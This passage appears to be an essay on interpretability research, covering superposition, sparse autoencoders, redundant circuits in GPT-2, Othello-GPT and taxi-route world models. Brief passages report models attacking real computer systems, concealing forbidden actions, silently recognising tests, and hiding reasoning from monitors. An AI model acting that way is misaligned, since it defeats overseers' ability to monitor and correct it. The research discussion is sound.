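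This line of argument could let a model's defenders explain away any failure. For example, Webb and colleagues found that language models did well at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf propose treating such a demand as separate from the competence if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. This criterion is sensible, but applying it requires some knowledge of which parts do what. People may therefore need mechanistic evidence as much to credit a model with an ability despite its failures as to deny it one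 despite its successes.

### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence to require depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a doctor gains one unit of benefit from relying on a model's diagnosis when it is right and loses 19 when it is wrong. Relying on the model is worthwhile only if the diagnosis is more than 95 percent likely to be right. Now suppose a developer's precautions against a dangerous ability do one unit of harm, while leaving a model with that ability unprotected would do 1,000. The precautions are worthwhile as soon as the probability that the model has the ability exceeds one in a thousand. Evidence of the same moderate strength can therefore justify both refusing to rely on a useful ability and taking precautions against a harmful one.

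Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a precautionary decision in May 2025. Its safety policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic announced these protections for Claude Opus 4 but said it had not determined whether the model had crossed that threshold. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer clearly do so. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model's weights and filters to block help with such weapons.

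Anthropic relied on behavioural evidence when it decided what precautions to take with Claude Opus 4. In one trial in the model's safety report, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the average was 42 percent, and Anthropic released that model under a lower level of protection. The trial tested written plans, so it did not establish that the model could help someone produce a working weapon. But the decision about precautions did not require that proof, and Anthropic acted without waiting for an explanation of how the model produced its help.

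## Dividing a language model's activity into human concepts

Explaining an ability through a language model's internal representations first requires dividing its activations into parts that people can name. Single units often don't work as these parts because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. For example, one unit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Units in language models also seemed hard to explain. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what GPT-2's units respond to. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a unit's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 units.

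### Rotation

In some layers, the units are only one of many equally good sets of axes. Suppose that a layer's activations form a vector *h*, and that the next layer simply multiplies *h* by a matrix of weights *V*. If we rotate *h* with a matrix *R* and rotate the weights back to match, the result stays the same:

(*V R*⁻¹)(*R h*) = *V h*.

For example, suppose (1, 0) represents a voiced sound and (0, 1) a fricative, and the next layer multiplies the two numbers by 2 and 3 and adds the results. The output is 2 for the voiced sound and 3 for the fricative. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, so that they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and change the next layer's weights to −0.71 and 3.54, the outputs are still 2 and 3. Each unit responded to one property before the rotation and responds to both afterwards, but no test of the network's outputs could detect the change.

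The argument applies, at least approximately, to the long vector that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. It doesn't apply to units that pass their input through a curve or a cut-off, because these functions act on each unit separately. If a cut-off replaced negative numbers with zero, the rotated fricative would become (0, 0.71) and the next layer would get 2.5 instead of 3. There is more reason to treat these units as natural parts, though training may still spread a property over several of them, as it did in NETtalk.

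If rotation were the only difficulty, the network would have at most as many features as dimensions, all at right angles to one another, and researchers could solve the problem by finding the right axes. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that features like these are enough to make units polysemantic when they don't line up with the units. So the cat-and-car unit does not by itself show that the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

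### Five features in two dimensions

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions are not at right angles to each other. For example, a plane can hold five features, each an arrow of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, uses a similar arrangement with "dog", "apple" and "heart" among the five concepts. We read a feature by multiplying each of the activation vector's two coordinates by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adding the results. The table gives the readings when one or two features are active at strength 1.

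| Active features | Dog (0°) | Apple (72°) | Heart (144°) | Fourth (216°) | Fifth (288°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and apple | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only "dog" is active, its two neighbours read 0.31. A later layer can filter these out by treating any reading below, say, 0.4 as zero. Two neighbours active together also cause no confusion. But when "dog" and "heart" are active together, each reads only 0.19, while "apple", which is inactive, reads 0.62. Anyone reading the features would report an apple. No other way of reading this vector alone could do better, because "dog" and "heart" together produce exactly the same vector as "apple" at strength 0.62.

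How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active one percent of the time, independently of the others, then confusing pairs like "dog" and "heart" account for about one percent of the times when any feature is active. If each is active 30 percent of the time, such pairs account for nearly a fifth. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so a language model is closer to the one percent case. It also has far more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two arrows chosen at random typically give a reading of only about 0.016 on each other.

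In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this with small networks trained on artificial data, where they knew every feature in advance. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. The networks shifted into superposition abruptly, and the features formed regular geometric shapes like the pentagon above. These results established that training can produce superposition. How much of it large language models contain remained an open question, because nobody has a list of their features to compare with.

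### Sparse autoencoders

If a few features are active at a time, researchers may be able to recover them by looking for a large dictionary of directions from which each activation vector needs only a few. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such a dictionary. In a common form, it computes

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

and training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activation vectors:

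*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

*x* is an activation vector from the language model, and *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of dictionary item *i*. The weights *e*ᵢ and the threshold *b*ᵢ determine when the item is active, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *c* is a constant vector. The first part of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second part penalizes activity, and the researcher chooses *λ* to set the size of the penalty. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. People or other language models label an item after inspecting the texts on which it is active.

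The penalty makes the dictionary sparse, but it can also favour a wrong answer. In the pentagon, an autoencoder that already had all five directions could reconstruct "dog" plus "heart" perfectly in two ways. It could set both to 1, with a penalty of 2*λ*, or set "apple" to 0.62, with a penalty of 0.62*λ*. The loss is lower for "apple" because the penalty is smaller.

In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in practical use. The largest of their three dictionaries had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at once, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for immunology, coding errors, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature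 responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. For 24 hours the public could use a version of the model in which Anthropic had added the bridge feature's direction at every word. This version mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the question. For that feature, researchers had both read a property from the activations and shown by intervention that it affected the output.

The dictionary from the same project was not a complete inventory of what the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Anyone who required a feature before crediting the model with knowledge would have wrongly concluded that it didn't know the rest. The dictionary may have been too small, and Templeton and colleagues thought there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

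### Different dictionaries for the same model

A drawback of a larger dictionary is that the extra items need not be new concepts. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary of six items describes it properly, but a larger dictionary may instead have nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The penalty favours the nine-item dictionary. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and have length 1, the six-item dictionary needs two active items for a red circle, and the penalty is 2*λ*. The nine-item dictionary needs one item, lying halfway between the two directions, and the penalty is only 1.41*λ*. Its loss is therefore lower, but it hides the fact that the model treats colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a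 dictionary could have an item for every example in its training data, which would explain nothing.

In feature splitting, one item in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, as "dog" might become a set of breeds. A related fault, feature absorption, is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using features for the first letter of a word. An item that seems to mean "starts with S" may be active on most such words but inactive on "short", because the item for "short" already includes the information about its first letter, and activating one item instead of two reduces the penalty. Someone who checked the first item on a sample of words could easily label it correctly but miss the exceptions, which would matter a good deal if the label were "deception".

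Training the same dictionary twice also gives different results. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only about 30 percent of those features. The autoencoders gave different descriptions of one network, whereas different NETtalk networks gave nearly the same tree.

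Patrick Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find a single correct set of basic parts, or "canonical units". They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary and found that items which looked basic often broke down into others. An item for Einstein, for instance, broke down into items for a scientist, Germany and a famous person. When they moved items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while others were finer versions of items it already had. No size of dictionary was both complete and made only of basic parts. They suggested choosing the size to suit the question.

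That advice is reasonable for many purposes, just as a city can reasonably be mapped by streets or by postal districts. If an intervention supports the claim that a certain direction is present and affects the output, that claim can be true whichever dictionary the direction came from. But a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Practical tests were discouraging too. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests from a model's activations better than probes built on autoencoder features, particularly for kinds of request missing from the training data. The team gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering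 to problems with direct practical value. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for general readers, describes a similar disappointment across the field. A feature labeled "God", for example, might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Losing to a linear probe is not decisive, though, because the probe's designer has to know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder may find a property nobody had thought of.

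### Were the units readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped to spread the view he now disputed. He re-examined the cat-and-car unit and concluded that it detects V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

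Cammarata's explanation for most of the remaining mixtures is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit's meaning grows related branches during training. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a commentary that quotes the essay at length, gives the example of a unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Another unit seemed to respond to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text, until Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found "pr" words there as well. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's range.)

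If this is right, it removes much of the difficulty for units with a curve or cut-off, which the rotation argument did not cover. But the improvement is smaller than the headline figures suggest. For GPT-2 XL, the share of readable units rose from 1.7 percent in 2023 to about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. The earlier figure counted units for which a short explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in activity, while the later one counted those that Cammarata judged to have one main meaning. The second standard is easier to meet, because a unit can have one main meaning and still be active for other reasons much of the time. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'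 Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata himself called the audit of language models preliminary.

Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that a unit that recognises pointed objects could mean something quite different in combination with another unit, and could even form part of a dangerous plan. So even if every unit had a clear label, the labels would not show what the network does with the units together.

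### Must everything in a network be a feature?

Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argues more generally against relying on such lists. Smith separates two claims that people often treat as one. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and Smith thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Many researchers also assume that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith doubts both the strong claim and this assumption. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and one could make the model safe by checking every item.

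Some directions may have a role in a computation without standing for anything in the text. For example, a program may need a variable to count the repetitions of a loop, but anyone who tried to work out the variable's meaning by collecting inputs on which it was high would probably fail. A direction's meaning may also depend on context. In small models, Smith found features that marked singular and plural nouns within one grammatical circuit, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested narrower meanings.

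A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A spreadsheet represents a price explicitly, because one cell stands for it. A chess player may also have an explicit picture of the board, much as one network trained on Othello moves has features for the squares. But the player must still determine which moves are legal on that pictured board, such as where a knight can go. If every such step needed another explicit representation, the explanation would never end. At some point the system must represent a rule tacitly, by behaving correctly without any part that stands for the rule. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which may choose a move because a deep search of possible continuations gave that move the better expected result. The program can choose well even though there may be no part of it from which anyone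 could read the reason.

A researcher may fail to find a feature because their dictionary of features is poor, or because the model represents what they are looking for only tacitly, so the failure does not show that the model lacks the ability. A catalogue of features also gives limited reassurance that a model has no dangerous goal, because the model could act as if it had a goal without representing it. Smith notes that animals behave as if they aimed to leave many offspring, without representing that aim anywhere.

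Some of Smith's readers defended features. One argued that we should expect directions wherever a network has to decide between two options, since a boundary then separates the options and one direction crosses it at a right angle. Another pointed out that existing methods cannot distinguish a network in which the strong claim is false from one in which it is true but the features mean nothing to people. Smith replied that researchers should try to make the claim testable. Its stronger versions seem to predict that a large, well-tuned dictionary would settle on one true set of features, and Smith knew of no evidence of this even in toy models. The later results on training the same dictionary twice also count against that prediction.

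Smith also conceded that sparse autoencoders recovered interesting features, as theory had predicted, and that this was a real success. An incomplete catalogue of features is enough to find an example of something worrying inside a model, but not to guarantee that nothing worrying is there. I expect most practical uses to require only finding examples.

Later work gives another reason to doubt that single directions are enough. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes language models that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, and years along smooth curves. A dictionary could list a separate direction for each day, but it would leave out the loop that places Sunday next to Monday.

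### Several circuits for one task

A defender of explanation might ask only for the circuit behind one ability instead of a catalogue of concepts, assuming that there is one circuit to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, mainly with a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". An answer counts as correct if the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing would score 50 percent.

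Chen and colleagues' method searches for a small set of connections between the model's components that can do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one such circuit, they repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4 percent of the total, and both scored 100 percent. Of the 2,351 connections in either circuit, 96 were in both, an overlap of 4.1 percent. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits scored between 91 and 100 percent and overlapped by 5 to 11 percent. When they ran the search for the first task twenty times, the circuits scored 99.6 percent on average, and only 11 of the 7,382 connections found in at least one circuit were in all twenty.

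Their reason is that a model's components add their contributions to a shared vector, and the answer depends on the total. Different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same total, just as 5 + 1 and 4 + 2 both make 6. With tens of thousands of connections, there are a great many such sets. Small differences between the totals don't matter as long as "Mary" still scores higher than "John".

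However, the circuits were more closely related than the figure of 4.1 percent suggests. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 connections, so 96 is about twice what chance would produce, even with a penalty for sharing. The 11 connections common to all twenty circuits could do the task by themselves more than 90 percent of the time, and just three of them scored 86.7 percent. These three were hard to replace. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the circuits they had already found, the average score fell to 52.3 percent, hardly better than guessing. When they instead excluded the three from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80 percent, though they did find good ones after splitting the task in two according to whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. No single one of the three was essential, since removing any one from the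 full model left its score at 99.8 percent or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent.

The result also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent when the circuits only had to produce the right name, and by 34 percent when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Requiring a closer match leaves fewer circuits that fit. Even then, a circuit that can do the task on its own may not be what produces the answer in the full model.

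Different tasks can also appear to use the same circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in the same model. With one method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models shared between 62 and 100 percent of their components, and the circuits for a logic task and for identifying the indirect object were identical. But circuits made of individual units barely overlapped. Describing a circuit in terms of large components may therefore give little information about which ability it supports.

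Queloz and Beckmann use the GPT-2 findings to support their warning about the localisation fallacy. An idle circuit shows that an answer has no sound basis only if that circuit is the only possible sound basis, which is false if the model has other sufficient circuits. Damage experiments can mislead in a similar way. When researchers suppress one of the components that copy the name "Mary" to the output in a small version of GPT-2, components in later layers partly compensate for the loss. If the answer stays the same after the damage, that doesn't prove the damaged component was idle before.

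Because a model may use several circuits for the same task, finding a sound circuit is stronger evidence about an ability than failing to find one. Showing that a sound circuit controls the answers in certain cases supports crediting the model with the ability in those cases. Failing to find that circuit in other cases removes one reason for credit but doesn't change the behavioural evidence. Having several circuits doesn't justify confidence, since one of them may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

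### Working without a full explanation

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much of the work on features and circuits, announced that it had changed its aims. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly been trying, over the long term, to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of detail.

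Lindsey's reasons concern the need for results as much as the difficulty of the old aim. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. The answer often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted, which researchers can study without explaining the whole network.

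*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a fixed dictionary. It trains one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a written description, and another copy to reconstruct the vector from it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, and the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. Even so, the method provided mechanistic evidence about a particular claim in time for the release decision.

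A hospital or software company that required a full explanation of how a language model works before crediting it with an ability would have to stop relying on language models for all but perhaps a few narrow tasks, even where the models had long records of good work. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) compares language models today to steam engines, which people used long before they understood how the engines worked, and whose study gave rise to thermodynamics. The comparison gives some support to crediting a model with an ability before understanding its internal representations, but an engine does one job that anyone can watch, whereas people put a language model to new uses every day.

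Requiring a full explanation before crediting a model with an ability would also apply to harmful abilities, which supporters of the requirement probably don't intend. Anthropic could not have treated Claude Opus 4's help with weapons planning as grounds for stronger protections, because it had test scores but no account of the mechanism. A developer could require full explanation only for useful abilities, on the grounds that mistakes about useful and harmful abilities have different consequences. But the same reasoning might justify accepting less than a full explanation when a useful ability carries little risk.

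## Othello moves and taxi routes

Board games and street maps let researchers check a network's representations against known facts, which they can rarely do with a large language model. When a network is trained only on lists of moves in a game, researchers still know the exact state of the board after every move and can test whether the network represents it. They have disagreed about whether a network trained on Othello games represents the board and whether one trained on taxi routes represents the street map.

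### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied but not the current colour of the disc on each one.

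In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network built like a small language model to continue lists of Othello moves. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four in the centre start full). It received no information about the rules, the board or the disc colours, and its training did not reward winning. One version learned from about 112,000 games between human players, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

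On games missing from its training data, the version trained on random games gave its highest probability to an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time. The figure was 5.17 percent for the version trained on human games and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Every game begins with one of four moves, so to test whether memorisation could explain this result, Li and colleagues trained another version on 20 million games without one of those openings. Its error rate on sequences it could not have seen was still only 0.02 percent. This evidence, all of it behavioural, was enough to credit the network with the ability to continue random games legally.

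The network might have relied on regularities in the lists of moves without keeping track of the board. To test this, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, were wrong on at least 20.4 percent of squares. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 25 percent of squares when applied to an untrained network, whose activations also carry traces of the moves. The trained network, rather than the probe, must therefore have done most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the board.

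They then adjusted the activations until the probe indicated a different state for one chosen square, let the network finish its computation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have stored replies to those boards, so this is good evidence that it works out its moves from a representation of the board.

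### Mine or yours

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with at most 75 percent for linear probes trained on colour.

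The first two moves of a game show why. Othello starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Let +1 stand for a disc owned by the player about to move, and −1 for an opponent's disc.

| Position | Next to play | Disc on D4 | Code for D4 | Disc on E5 | Code for E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | White | black | −1 | black | −1 |
| After White replies E6 | Black | black | +1 | white | −1 |

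The disc on D4 stays black throughout, but its code changes sign because it is now Black's turn. The disc on E5 changes colour, but its code stays the same. A linear probe multiplies the code by a fixed weight and compares the result with a cut-off, so a probe that correctly classifies D4 as black after the first move will classify it as white after the second.

Adding whose turn it is to the probe's input does not help. If *m* is the code above, and *t* is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, the colour is the product *m* × *t*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates the two colours. The A–C code for speech sounds had the same problem. A flexible probe succeeds because it can in effect multiply *m* by *t*.

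This also explains the accuracy of the linear colour probes. About 53 percent of the squares in the test positions were empty, and whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76.5 percent of the time (53 percent plus half of the remaining 47). The best linear colour probes in the two studies scored 75 and 80 percent.

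Nanda and colleagues confirmed their interpretation by changing the model's activations. Adding a single direction, "mine" or "yours", changed the owner of a disc on the represented board and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

They warned against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" can use one set of rules for every turn, even though black and white seem the obvious categories to a person looking at the board. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that Othello-GPT didn't represent the board. A failed search is much stronger evidence that a network lacks the concept in the form researchers tested than that it lacks the ability they hoped to explain.

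Someone could abuse this lesson by answering every failed search with the suggestion that the right concept has not been found yet. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, named the alternative concept, read it from the activations and used it to change the network's moves.

### Many local rules

A person would reconstruct the board by replaying the game and turning over the trapped discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it has only eight layers of computation and a game can last 60 moves. It seems instead to combine many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one unit in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and other units have to correct it.

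Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by building a decision tree for each unit, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the unit will be. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units. They then chose a pattern of discs that makes a certain move legal and switched off the units whose rules matched it. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8 percent of positions where a different pattern did. The effect was specific to the chosen pattern, as the rules predicted, but it usually fell far short of eliminating the move, so other parts of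 the network must contribute to the same moves.

The network may not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network had often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. An empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move by that stage of the game, so a simpler method might be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

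A collection of local rules can amount to tracking the board, since together the rules produce a board that is almost always right. Queloz and Beckmann call denying this the heuristic exclusion fallacy. But local rules affect what we should expect in untested positions. A person who knows the flanking rule can apply it anywhere, whereas a network that learned it separately for each stretch of the board may fail to apply it where training gave it little practice.

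Othello-GPT's reliability varies. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. This is compatible with the figure of 0.01 percent because Li and colleagues counted only the network's top choice. A program that always plays the top choice will almost never break the rules, but one that picks moves at random using the same probabilities will break them fairly often near the end of the game. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the conditions of the ability must therefore include the method of choosing moves.

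Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the network's activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, their measure ranked the illegal one higher about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Computing it on the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75 percent, which is still too low for flagging illegal moves reliably.

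Other recent work has mostly strengthened the claim that the network represents the board. A probe can score well on many squares without tracking captures, because discs often keep their first colour, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that records where each player has moved but never turns a disc over. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99 percent accuracy and achieved 92 percent of the improvement over that baseline that tracking captures could provide. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, noted that separate probes for each square ignore that squares and owners are different kinds of thing. They used a probe that combines the two by multiplication, much as Smolensky's method combines a person with a role, and found structure that the separate directions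 share.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the original experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves at a time, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a simple mapping could closely align one model's internal representations with another's, which they regard as stronger evidence for a shared board than probes provide. This answers the worry that the board is an artefact of one network or one probe. However, the models were all trained on the same games, so some of the similarity could come from the moves themselves, and agreement between models doesn't show that any of them uses the shared representations.

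### Legal turns and an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned the world behind its data. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, can score over 99 percent on a test of legal moves, because hardly any position has a full column.

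They proposed a stricter standard. Suppose a sequence of moves *s* leads to the state *q*. A network has recovered the world if, for every such *s* and *q*,

continuations the network can produce after *s* = continuations that are valid from *q*.

In practice, Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as one the network can produce if it gives each step a probability above 1 percent. The standard implies that two different routes to the same state should leave the network with the same continuations, which is easy to test. They also ran a detour test, in which they sometimes replaced the network's choice with the legal move it ranked lowest.

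They applied these tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT and to networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed a ride's start and destination, then its moves, such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, and a larger one from 91 million random walks through the streets. The table gives the percentage of complete games or rides that were valid, with and without detours, and the score for treating two routes to the same state alike.

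| Network and training data | Valid when the network chooses every move | Valid with 10 percent of moves replaced | Same state, same continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Othello, human games | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Taxi, random walks | 99 | 100 | 50 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99 | 6 | 10 |

The Othello results support the credit given to the network trained on random games and undermine any similar credit for the one trained on human games. Flexible probes had been wrong about only 9.4 percent of squares at the second network's best layer, which suggests a fairly accurate internal board, but a few unfamiliar moves were enough to ruin its games. Behavioural tests exposed a weakness that the probes had made look minor. Human players choose from a narrow range of sensible moves, so the training games rarely included the positions that follow from odd ones.

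The taxi networks did well on ordinary tests. Nearly all their turns were legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97 percent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing 1 percent of that network's moves, its share of valid rides fell from 99 to 66 percent. The network trained on random walks handled detours much better. Its share of valid rides was still 51 percent when they replaced three quarters of its moves.

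They also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes, using a program that added a false street only when the real ones couldn't account for a route. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional random errors could explain this, they inserted errors at the same rate into correct routes. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

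### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction per intersection. By comparing new activations at layer 18 with these averages, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of the intersections.

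To check that the network uses these directions, they changed the position encoded in its activations without moving the taxi. With the taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its true position and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. In 200 trials, the network chose the turn that was correct from the other intersection 93 percent of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it 8 percent of the time when they used the directions of random intersections.

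The evidence for streets is good but weaker than the evidence for intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, then fed the network a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 percent of streets. A separate probe identified the correct next intersection in 89.2 percent of cases. Beckmann and colleagues describe the map as highly faithful. That seems fair for the intersections and somewhat generous for the streets, though some of the misses may have occurred because the test was artificial.

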